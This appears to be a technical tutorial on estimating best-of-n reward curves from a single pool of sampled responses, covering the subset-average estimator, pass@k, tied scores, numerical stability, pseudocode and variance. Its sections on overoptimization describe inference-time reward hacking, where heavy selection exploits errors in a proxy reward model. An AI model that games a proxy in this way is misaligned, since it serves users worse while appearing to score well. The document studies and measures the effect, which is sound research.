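# Estimating best-of-n reward curves from one pool of samples

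## Best-of-n sampling and its two reward curves

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates text partly at random, so its reply to the same question can vary. Best-of-n, also called rejection sampling or reranking, draws n replies, scores each with an automatic grader, and keeps the one with the highest score. The method is crude, but it can compete with more elaborate ones. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI reports that taking the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in its web-browsing question-answering system.

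Best-of-n sampling takes more computation because the model generates n replies for every one that reaches the user. Also, because the grader is imperfect, selecting strongly on its grades can make the replies worse. Choosing n well therefore requires knowing how quality changes as n grows.

### The two curves

A *prompt* is the text that goes into the model, and a *response* is the text that comes out. Let x be a prompt and Y₁, …, Yₙ be n responses to it that the model produces independently.

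Every response has two scores. The *proxy reward* s(x, y) is used to select among responses. It usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The *true reward* r(x, y) measures what we care about, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a careful reader finds the advice useful. True rewards are usually too slow or too expensive to collect for every response, so the proxy is used instead. In many experiments a large reward model stands in for the human judges, and researchers call its score the *gold reward*.

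Let Y* be the response with the highest proxy reward among the n. The two best-of-n curves are

S(n) = E[ s(x, Y*) ], the proxy curve, and

R(n) = E[ r(x, Y*) ], the true-reward curve.

E is an average over all prompts of the relevant kind and, for each prompt, over all sets of n responses the model might produce. At n = 1 there is no selection, so each curve starts at the plain model's average reward.

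The proxy curve never falls as n grows, because adding a response to a set can't lower the set's highest proxy score. The true reward curve R(n) can fall, however, because the response is chosen without using the true reward.

### Why the true-reward curve can peak and fall

Suppose a couple chooses a holiday flat only by its photographs. If they pick the best photographs from five listings, they avoid the dingy flats, and owners who look after a flat tend to photograph it decently. If they pick from five thousand, the best photographs belong to owners who paid for a wide-angle lens and a retoucher, and some of those owners cropped out a nearby motorway. As the couple considers more listings, the photographs of the chosen flat keep getting better, but the holiday gets better at first and then worse.

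This pattern is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the word for optimizing a proxy so far that the true objective suffers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it more precisely as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. It happens on real tasks such as school mathematics problems, for which Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, plot a proxy score that rises throughout and an accuracy that peaks and then declines.

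A common explanation is the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item. Likewise, the top scorer among many responses is likely to be one that the proxy overrates. This explains why the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, but not why the true reward would fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true reward is normally distributed and the proxy equals it plus independent normal noise, a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average. A fall therefore requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Longer answers are better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it well past the point where it helps.

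Proxy error alone does not guarantee a peak either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-n does no harm at any n.

The upper end of the proxy ranking therefore matters most. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines Q(u) as the average true reward of responses at position u in that ranking, where u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. It shows that R(n) depends on the proxy only through Q, and that R(n) can fall only if Q turns downward somewhere. Under its model, in which true reward is bounded and the proxy adds independent error to it, the shape of the error distribution determines how R(n) changes as n grows. With Gaussian errors, R(n) keeps rising. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, it levels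 off, and with very heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the plain model's average. Real errors may depend on quality, and if they are largest for the worst responses, best-of-n can do worse than picking a response at random.

Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes for the true-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. The curve can also turn more than once, although they state that it has at most one turn for any bounded true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that R(n) has no more turns than Q has, and R(n) can turn several times if Q does. For example, if Q is a cubic polynomial, its four coefficients can be chosen to give R(n) any four values at n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A single peak is a common and reasonable working assumption, but it is an assumption about the proxy.

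### How far selection moves the model

Many researchers plot the two curves against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much selection has taken place, instead of against n. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. Here P is the distribution of responses after best-of-n and Q is that of the plain model (this Q is unrelated to the ranking curve above). The KL divergence is therefore the average, over responses that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

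For best-of-n the answer is a formula in n alone:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

A response's position u in the proxy ranking is the share of the plain model's responses that score below it, so u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the plain model. The winner of n lies below u only if all n responses do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability density at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the plain model is the average among winners of the logarithm of that factor, log n + (n−1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n among winners, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. OpenAI offers a rougher intuition, that best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give log n.

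| n | log n | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.636 | 0.798 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 3.175 | 1.782 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 5.909 | 2.431 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 10.002 | 3.163 |

The square root appears because Gao and colleagues plot their curves against it. Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about four nats. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to drop, and best-of-n needs an n of about 60,000 to apply that much optimization. This comparison is loose, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. They advise against using KL to compare different methods, though along a single best-of-n curve it is just another way to express n.

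The formula holds only if the proxy has no ties, including those that arise when the model produces the same response twice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the formula in a footnote without this condition, as do many later papers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if selection always returned the better one, the divergence would be only log 2, or 0.693, but the formula gives 3.175 at n = 64. They also proved that if no single response has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For paragraphs of free text, δ is usually tiny and the formula is fine, but for one-word answers it can be badly wrong.

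Ties between different responses are common too. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) stored proxy rewards in a low-precision number format, and only 6 to 40 percent of the values in their pools of 960 responses were distinct. This shifted their best-of-n curve, which measures the winner's rank, by at most about 0.001 for n of 80 and above. The divergence is more sensitive to ties at large n. If a share q of all responses ties for the top score and the tie is broken at random, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/q) for any n.

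### Bias, variance and standard error

Computing S(n) or R(n) exactly would take every response the model could give, so we estimate them from a sample, and a second sample would give a somewhat different estimate. An estimation method is *unbiased* if its estimates, over endless repetitions, average out to the true value. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of those estimates from their own average. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the reward. A useful method needs low variance as well as little or no bias, since its estimates can scatter widely around the right value or cluster around a wrong one. As a rule of thumb, the range from two standard errors below an unbiased estimate to two above it contains the true value about 95% of the time.

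A best-of-n curve has two separate sources of scatter. One is the choice of prompts: another hundred prompts might have been harder. The other is the luck of the responses that the model happened to give to these prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a model's average test score in just this way, and the split carries over to each point of the curve. With P prompts and m independent runs of best-of-n on each,

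variance = (B + W/m) / P,

where B is the variance between prompts (how much the expected reward of the winner differs from one prompt to another) and W is the variance within a prompt (how much the winner's reward varies from run to run). More runs shrink only W/m, whereas more prompts shrink both parts.

Miller works through an example where answers are either right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In this example, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from differences between questions. He also warns that treating several answers to one question as independent observations makes the standard error too small.

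One response per prompt gives the best-of-n curve only at n = 1, and a point at n = 1,000 needs at least 1,000 responses to the same prompt. Without this requirement, using many prompts with one response each would give the lowest variance for a fixed total number of responses. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows this result for a different average with the same two-part variance.

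### The naive method and its cost

The direct way to estimate R(n) is to draw n fresh responses to a prompt, record the true reward of the one with the highest proxy reward, and average this over m repetitions and all prompts. The estimate is unbiased, but computing the whole curve takes a lot of compute because each n needs new samples.

If the winner is right 60 percent of the time on a prompt, one run has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a standard error of 0.49. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard error to 0.049, so 100 runs per prompt is not excessive. One run at each n from 1 to 1,000 takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 responses, so 100 runs at each n take about 50 million responses for one prompt.

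A sparser grid needs far fewer responses. The eleven sizes 1, 2, 4, ..., 512 and 1,000 take 2,023 responses for one run each and 202,300 for a hundred runs each. With P = 100 prompts that is still some 20 million responses, and the peak of the curve probably lies between two of the eleven points. The points are also harder to compare than they need to be. Each n has its own fresh responses, so the errors at n = 256 and n = 512 are independent, and the standard error of the difference between the two estimates on our example prompt is 0.069, larger than that of either point. Noise of that size can easily hide a small decline after the peak.

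*WebGPT* calls this approach "very wasteful" because each run uses n answers that are not reused for other values of n. Yet a single run at n = 1,000 contains ten separate sets of 100 responses and a thousand sets of one, each of which is a valid run at its own n. In its appendix, *WebGPT* proposes drawing N responses once per prompt and averaging over all the sets of n that they contain. At N = 1,000, this would take 100,000 responses for the hundred prompts instead of 20 million. This works only if one set of N responses can be used for every n up to N.

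## Averaging over every subset of the pool

Suppose the pool holds six responses to one prompt and we want to estimate the true reward of best-of-2. We could split the pool into three pairs, keep the response with the higher proxy reward from each pair, and average the three true rewards. Each pair is a run of best-of-2, so the average is unbiased. But a different split of the same six responses could give a different average, and we have no reason to prefer either split.

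The subset-average estimator avoids the choice by using every pair. For a general n it takes every set of n responses in the pool, finds the response with the highest proxy reward in each set, and averages the true rewards of these winners:

R̂(n) = (sum of the winners' true rewards over all sets of n) / C(N, n).

The hat marks an estimate. C(N, n), read "N choose n", is the number of ways to choose n things from N, and equals N! / (n! (N−n)!).

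A pool of useful size has too many sets to list. With N = 1,000 and n = 500, there are about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹. But the winner of a set depends only on the order of the proxy rewards, so we can count how many sets each response wins without listing them.

### Counting the wins

A response's rank is its position when the pool is sorted by proxy reward, from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

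The response at rank i wins a set if the set contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are i − 1 responses below it, so it wins C(i−1, n−1) sets. Dividing by the number of all sets gives its *rank weight*,

wᵢ = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

which is the share of sets that it wins. If rᵢ is the true reward of the response at rank i, the estimate is

R̂(n) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ, with i running from n to N.

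The sum starts at n because a response with fewer than n − 1 others below it can't rank first in a set of n. The proxy curve uses the same weights with proxy rewards in place of true ones. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives the estimator in this form, with one "evaluation reward" that can be either the proxy or the gold reward.

The weights sum to one, because every set has exactly one winner and so the wins add up to the number of sets. In symbols,

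C(n−1, n−1) + C(n, n−1) + … + C(N−1, n−1) = C(N, n).

Mathematicians call this the hockey-stick identity because, in Pascal's triangle, the terms on the left lie along a diagonal and their sum sits just off its end, like the blade of a stick. OpenAI points out that the counting argument already proves it.

The estimate is a weighted average of the true rewards in the pool, and n affects only the weights. At n = 1 every response has weight 1/N, so the estimate is the plain average. The top response is selected from every set that contains it, so its weight is n/N, which reaches 1 at n = N.

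### A pool of six

Let the six responses have proxy rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and true rewards 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 1 in the same order. The proxy ranks the first five correctly but badly overrates the last.

| n | Number of sets | Sets won by ranks 1 to 6 | True-reward estimate | Proxy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.17 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 15 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.80 | 4.67 |
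| 3 | 20 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 2.70 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 15 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 10 | 2.27 | 5.60 |
| 5 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 | 1.67 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The true-reward estimate peaks at n = 2 and falls from there, while the proxy estimate keeps rising.

The value at n = 2 is easy to check by hand. Naming the responses by rank, the 15 pairs are:

- {1,2}, where rank 2 wins with a true reward of 1
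- {1,3} and {2,3}, where rank 3 wins with 2
- {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}, where rank 4 wins with 4
- {1,5}, {2,5}, {3,5} and {4,5}, where rank 5 wins with 5
- {1,6}, {2,6}, {3,6}, {4,6} and {5,6}, where rank 6 wins with 1

The total is 1 + 4 + 12 + 20 + 5 = 42, and 42/15 = 2.80.

Cutting the pool into three pairs can give an estimate far from 2.80. The pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} give (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.00, and the pairs {1,6}, {2,5} and {3,4} give (1 + 5 + 4)/3 = 3.33. The average over all possible cuts is again 2.80, since every pair appears in equally many cuts. Averaging a few thousand random sets from the pool would also come close to 2.80, with some noise from the random drawing. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), which compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning for image generators, uses the exact average so that its curves "contain no resampling noise".

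### Why the estimate is unbiased

If we choose three positions in the pool before looking at any scores, say the first, fourth and ninth, the responses there are equivalent to a fresh best-of-3 draw, because the model produced them independently. The expected true reward of their winner is therefore the true best-of-3 reward for this prompt. The same reasoning applies to any n positions, so the estimate is an average of C(N, n) quantities that each have the true best-of-n reward as their expected value. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the estimate is unbiased.

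The last step uses *linearity of expectation*, which holds even when the quantities are dependent, as they are here because the sets overlap heavily. In the pool of six, for example, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} share two members. The overlap makes the estimate noisier than one from C(N, n) separate runs, but it does not change its expected value. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic (U for unbiased), and its theory goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding.

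The curve for many prompts is the average of the per-prompt estimates at each n, with each estimate computed from that prompt's own pool. Merging the pools first would be a mistake, because sets would mix answers to different prompts, and best-of-n chooses only among answers to the same prompt.

The argument requires the N responses to be independent draws from the same model, for the same prompt, with the same settings. In practice, people break these conditions without noticing. Removing duplicates from the pool breaks them, because a response that the model gives often should also appear often in the pool. Dropping responses that look bad breaks them too.

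The settings include the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the model's responses are. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the best temperature for one small code model was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. A pool drawn at 0.8 gives the whole curve for that temperature only.

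The proxy must also be fixed before anyone looks at the pool. If someone trains or tunes the reward model on these responses, its scores on them are no longer typical of its scores on new ones.

Lastly, n can't exceed N. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows that no formula gives an unbiased estimate for larger n in the simplest case, where answers are just right or wrong. If a response is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is right is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, a polynomial of degree n in p. By a theorem of Kolmogorov, N draws allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree N or less.

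### Pass@k, the same formula for a perfect proxy

Programmers can often check an answer automatically by running tests. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. With n in place of k, pass@n is the true-reward curve of best-of-n when the proxy and the true reward are both 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose c of the N responses are right. A set of n fails only if all its members come from the N − c wrong ones, and there are C(N−c, n) such sets. So

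pass@n = 1 − C(N−c, n) / C(N, n).

The rank weights give the same result. The wrong answers fill ranks 1 to N − c, and by the hockey-stick identity their weights add up to C(N−c, n)/C(N, n). The right answers have the remaining weight. They tie for the top score, but their order doesn't matter because each has a reward of 1.

To see how far a real proxy can fall short of this, we can count a response in the pool of six as right if its true reward is 4 or more. The responses at ranks 4 and 5 are then right, so c = 2.

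| n | Pass@n | Share of sets where the proxy picks a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Pass@n is the ceiling for any proxy, and it never falls as n grows. Real proxies stay well below it. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of their code model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. One attempt solved 37.7 percent of the problems, and at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests for 77.5 percent. Choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, a proxy that needs no tests, solved 44.5 percent. Bhatnagar found a similar gap for images. On prompts that ask for three objects in three given colours, a perfect picker with 16 images per prompt succeeded on 66.1 percent, and a vision-language model that picked from the same 16 succeeded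 on 24.7 percent.

The formula also assumes that the tests are right. If the score is a noisy judgement, the winner's curse applies here too. Shah and Li (2026) warn in *Holdout Best-of-N* that using the same scores to pick the winner and grade it can overstate its expected reward.

Another mistake is to use the wrong counts in the formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that take a single program and set N to the number of its test cases and c to the number it passes. A program that fails 4 of 10 tests would then have a pass@5 of 100 percent, because any five tests include at least one that it passes. This calculation draws subsets of one program's tests, so it doesn't measure what five separate attempts would achieve.

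### Where the formula came from

Machine-learning researchers had already met this problem when tuning models. A researcher who trains a model many times with different settings and reports the best result should say how much of that result is due to the number of tries. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that a popular estimate of the expected best of n tries was biased, and derived an unbiased one.

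Pass@k is older than its formula. In 2019 researchers computed it by drawing k programs per problem and counting the problems that at least one program solved. Chen and colleagues noted in July 2021 that this can have high variance, so they drew 200 programs per problem and used the formula above for every k up to 100. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased uses the number of right answers, c, which has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The chance of a given c is C(N, c) pᶜ (1−p)ᴺ⁻ᶜ. Multiplying this by C(N−c, n)/C(N, n) turns the factor C(N, c) into C(N−n, c), and summing over c leaves (1−p)ⁿ, the probability that n fresh attempts all fail.

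They also warned against computing 1 − (1−p̂)ⁿ from the share of right answers, p̂ = c/N. This with-replacement estimator is too low on average, and it is easy to confuse with the unbiased one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the unbiased formula correctly, then gives an example with 50 right answers out of 200 and puts pass@10 at about 0.94. That matches the with-replacement estimate of 0.944, while the unbiased formula gives 0.948.

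The version with two different rewards appeared in December 2021, in Appendix I of *WebGPT*. OpenAI wanted to predict how much people would like the answers that best-of-n picked. Scoring those answers with the same reward model that picked them would have been circular, so the researchers trained a second reward model on a separate part of the data. They sorted each pool by the first model's scores and averaged the second model's scores with the rank weights. This estimate was a good predictor of human preference up to n = 64. They expected it to be too optimistic for much larger n, because heavy selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

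Later work on overoptimization uses the same formula. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it for its gold-reward curves. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which studies reward models for questions about images, applies it to a pool of 64 responses, with grades from GPT-4o as the true reward. Any score can serve as the true reward, because the formula uses it only as the number that the weights multiply.

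Walder and Karkhanis extended pass@k from right-or-wrong answers to rewards on a continuous scale. They estimate the expected highest reward among n responses, so they sort the pool by the same reward they average. This gives the proxy curve S(n) with the reward itself as the proxy, and they use it to train models that have several attempts at each problem. Their proof is the one above, which averages over sets. Sorting by the true reward also shows what a perfect proxy would achieve. In the pool of six, the sorted true rewards are 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The estimate is 3.33 at n = 2 and 4.05 at n = 3, compared with 2.80 and 2.70 for the actual proxy.

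### Tied scores

The derivation assumed that all proxy scores differ, but often they don't. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 produces ties in every pool of more than ten responses. Rounding also produces ties.

If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the right treatment is to let a tied group win its sets together. Let E be the number of responses in the pool that score at most as high as the group, including the group itself, and let L be the number that score strictly lower. The group has the top score in a set exactly when the whole set comes from the E responses and at least one member is not among the L. So the group wins

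C(E, n) − C(L, n)

sets, where C(L, n) is zero if L is less than n. Every member of the group is equally likely to be the winner, so each of these sets contributes the group's average true reward. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the estimate remains unbiased with this rule, for any pool of at least n responses.

The rank weights need no change. By the hockey-stick identity again, the weights of ranks L + 1 to E add up to (C(E, n) − C(L, n))/C(N, n). So it is enough to replace each tied response's true reward with its group's average and then use the ordinary formula, as Bhatnagar does.

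When responses tie on proxy score, the correct estimate uses their average reward, whatever their order in the file. Take a pool of four with proxy scores 1, 2, 2 and 2, where one of the three tied responses is right (true reward 1) and every other response in the pool is wrong (true reward 0). For n = 2, each of the six pairs contains at least one tied response, so a tied response always wins and the correct estimate is the tied group's average reward, 1/3. The weights of ranks 1 to 4 are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so leaving the ties in file order would give 1/6, 2/6 or 3/6, depending on where the right response falls.

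| Place of the right answer among the tied three | Estimate with file order | Estimate with group average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the file keeps the responses in the order the model produced them, the right answer is equally likely to be in any of the three places, and the errors average out over many prompts, leaving only some needless noise. But many files are in a different order. A grading script may save the right answers first, or someone may have sorted the file by true reward to inspect it. With right answers first, every prompt like this one gives 0.17 instead of 0.33, and more prompts do not help because all the errors are in the same direction. The error gets worse at larger n, and at n = 4 file order gives 0 or 1, depending on which response comes last.

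If a system instead breaks ties by a rule, such as taking the shortest response, that rule is part of the selection. The estimate should apply it too, in this case by sorting on score first and length second.

The most extreme ties come from a proxy that only says pass or fail, such as a few public tests that stand in for a longer hidden suite. Suppose c responses pass the public tests, with an average true reward a, and the others have an average true reward b. The formula for tied groups gives

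R̂(n) = a × pass@n + b × (1 − pass@n),

where pass@n refers to the public tests. As n grows, the estimate moves steadily from the pool's plain average towards a. For a single prompt it can only rise or only fall, so a peak in the curve for such a proxy has to come from averaging prompts of both kinds.

Jacobson and colleagues measured the winner's rank rather than its true reward. They gave tied responses the average of the ranks that the group covers. This can only lower the winner's expected rank, since the highest of several averages is never more than the average of the highest values, but the drop is tiny. Ties can still matter for true rewards, because one of two responses with the same score may be right and the other wrong.

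### Computing the weights

The formulas fail for quite modest pools when coded exactly as written. C(67, 33) is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, too large for a signed 64-bit integer. Ordinary floating-point numbers go up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, which is smaller than both 171! and C(1030, 515). Chen and colleagues warn that the direct calculation is numerically unstable, and *CodeGen* (2022), which also used pools of 200, repeats the warning and adopts their code.

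The remedy is to cancel factors before multiplying. For pass@n nearly everything cancels:

C(N−c, n) / C(N, n) = the product of (1 − n/m) for m from N−c+1 to N.

With N = 6, c = 2 and n = 3, this is (1 − 3/5)(1 − 3/6) = 0.2, so pass@3 is 0.8, as in the table above. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so nothing can overflow. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design with language models, implements this as a two-line function. The first line returns 1 if there are fewer than n wrong answers, since every set of n then contains a right one. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* adds logarithms instead, which works equally well but needs the same first line to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

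For the rank weights, Walder and Karkhanis cancel factors in a similar way:

wᵢ = n/(N−n+1) × the product of (i−j)/(N−j+1) for j from 1 to n−1.

They thank a reader, Ruixu Zhou, for correcting an error in the published version of this equation, which is a fair warning to anyone who copies such formulas without testing them. The product is stable, but it takes n − 1 factors for each weight. It is cheaper to get each weight from its neighbour. The top weight is n/N, and going down the ranks,

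wᵢ₋₁ = wᵢ × (i−n)/(i−1).

For N = 6 and n = 3 this gives 3/6 = 0.5, then 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3, then 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15, then 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05. These weights match the 10, 6, 3 and 1 sets out of 20 in the table. Starting from the top is safe because the top weight is the largest, so if weights far below it become too small for the computer to represent and turn into zeros, the sum is almost unchanged. Starting from the bottom would mean starting from 1/C(N, n), which for large pools is itself too small to represent, so every later weight would also be zero.

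A program that needs a single weight can use log-factorials, which most numerical libraries provide through the log-gamma function:

log wᵢ = log n + log (i−1)! + log (N−n)! − log (i−n)! − log N!.

This loses some precision because it subtracts large numbers from each other. For N = 60,000, the logarithm of N! is about 600,000, but the weight is still accurate to about nine or ten digits, far more precise than any reward.

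The computation is small. Sorting takes on the order of N log N steps, once per prompt. Each n then needs one pass down the ranks, so the whole curve takes 1 + 2 + … + N steps, which is 500,500 for N = 1,000. The naive method needed the same number of *responses* for one run at each n. The weights depend only on N and n, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every prompt. For a pool of 1,000, the full table of weights takes about 8 megabytes. Handling ties adds no noticeable time, because finding the groups of tied responses takes one pass through the sorted list. Even with K separate scores for each response, Shah and Li's method averages over all sets and ties in on the order of N K log N operations.

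### Pseudocode and tests

The function below takes the proxy and true rewards of one prompt's pool and returns the estimate for every n. Ranks start at 1.

```
curve(proxy, reward):
    N = number of responses
    sort the responses by proxy, lowest first
    replace each tied response's reward by its group's average
    for n = 1 to N:
        w = n / N
        total = 0
        for i = N down to n:
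            total = total + w * reward[i]
            if i > n:
                w = w * (i - n) / (i - 1)
        estimate[n] = total
    return estimate
```

For the proxy curve, call it with the proxy rewards in both places. For pass@n, do the same with the 0/1 scores.

There are several ways to get this short function wrong. Sorting in the wrong direction gives the lowest-scoring response the largest weight, so the program estimates worst-of-n. For the pool of six, it would return 1.53 at n = 2 instead of 2.80. Neither checking that the weights sum to one nor checking the result at n = 1, where all the weights are equal, catches this mistake. Another common mistake occurs in languages that count from zero. The response at position t has t others below it, so its number of wins is C(t, n−1), and someone who copies C(i−1, n−1) with t for i shifts every weight by one rank. Checking the sum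 does catch this mistake, since the weights for the pool of six at n = 2 add up to 10/15.

A brute-force test that applies the definition to every subset catches all of these. It is too slow for anything but testing.

```
brute_force(proxy, reward, n):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for every set A of n different responses in the pool:
        top = highest proxy in A
        total = total + average reward of the members of A
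                        whose proxy equals top
        count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

A test can run both functions on random pools of eight responses, with proxy scores drawn from 1, 2 and 3 so that ties are certain, and true rewards drawn from a wider range. A pool of eight has only 255 non-empty subsets, so the test can check every n for a thousand pools in seconds. The two functions should agree to about twelve digits. If they agree on pools without ties but differ on pools with them, the error is in the group averages.

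Brute force can't check the large pools where overflow and rounding cause trouble, but ranks provide an exact test at any size. If the ranks 1 to N serve as both proxy and true reward, the estimate must equal n(N+1)/(n+1). This formula gives the proxy column for the pool of six, where the value at n = 3 is 3 × 7/4 = 5.25. Dividing by N + 1 gives n/(n+1), the curve that Jacobson and colleagues use as the theoretical value for the winner's position in the ranking. For N = 1,000 and n = 500, the function should return 999.002, while a version that multiplies out the factorials will return an error or no number.

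## How few responses decide the curve at large n

The estimates for different n are all unbiased, but they become less precise as n grows and the weight moves onto fewer responses. To find out how fast precision falls, we need the variance of the estimate, first for one prompt and then for an average over many prompts.

### The variance for one prompt

The subset average is a U-statistic. Hoeffding's 1948 paper *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* developed the theory of U-statistics and derived their variance.

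The variance of an average is the mean covariance over all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero if they are independent. The winners of two sets are independent if the sets have no response in common. Sets that share responses may have the same winner, so their winners' rewards tend to rise and fall together. Let ζ_c (zeta) be the covariance between the winners' rewards in two sets that share exactly c responses. Two identical sets share all n responses, so ζₙ is the variance of the reward from a single run of best-of-n on this prompt.

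Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 25* gets the variance by counting pairs. If we fix one set, there are C(n, c) ways to choose the members it shares with another and C(N−n, n−c) ways to fill the other's remaining places. So

variance = Σ [ C(n, c) C(N−n, n−c) / C(N, n) ] ζ_c, with c running from 1 to n.

The term in square brackets is the probability that two sets drawn at random from the pool share c responses. In the pool of six at n = 2, each pair shares one response with 8 of the 15 pairs, both with itself, and none with the other 6, so the variance is (8ζ₁ + ζ₂)/15.

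We rarely know the ζ values, but they obey a chain of inequalities, which *On Differentially Private U Statistics* (2024) lists among the standard facts:

ζ₁ ≤ ζ₂/2 ≤ ζ₃/3 ≤ … ≤ ζₙ/n.

It follows that ζ_c is at least cζ₁ and at most (c/n)ζₙ. Each member of one set has probability n/N of belonging to the other, so two random sets share n²/N responses on average. Putting these together gives a lower and an upper bound:

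n²ζ₁/N ≤ variance ≤ (n/N) ζₙ.

The upper bound is the variance we would get by splitting the pool into N/n separate groups and averaging the rewards of their winners, which are independent. Averaging over all subsets therefore never gives a higher variance than splitting the pool. The lower bound includes only the variance that responses contribute individually. ζ₁ is small if knowing one member of a set reveals little about the reward of its winner.

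Hoeffding's paper already contained both bounds. Nikoo, Zhang and Leung (2026) improved them in *Sharp upper and lower bounds on the variance of U-statistics* for U-statistics whose ζ₁ is zero. Where ζ₁ is positive, as it normally is here, Hoeffding's bounds are unchanged. They also proved that the variance reaches either bound only if the quantity computed for each set is a sum of separate contributions from its members. The winner's reward is not such a sum, so for n between 2 and N − 1 the variance lies strictly between the two bounds.

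Textbooks often approximate the variance by its lower bound and treat the estimate as normally distributed. Hoeffding proved that this works as N grows with n fixed, but a best-of-n curve extends to n = N, where the approximation fails. *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (2025) points out that when n grows with N, the part of the variance that the textbook formula relies on may vanish. For large n, it is easier to look at the rank weights directly.

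### Where the weight goes

The top response has weight n/N, and each step down from rank i multiplies the weight by (i−n)/(i−1). At the top of the pool this factor is (N−n)/(N−1), which is almost exactly 1 − n/N, and it changes very slowly over the next few dozen ranks of a large pool. Writing p for n/N, the weights from the top down are roughly

p, p(1−p), p(1−p)², p(1−p)³, …

With N = 8,192 and n = 1,024, p is 1/8 and the weights start at 0.125, 0.109, 0.096 and 0.084. The top 8 responses account for about 66 percent of the total weight, the top 15 for about 87 percent, and the top 35 for about 99 percent, leaving about 1 percent for the other 8,157.

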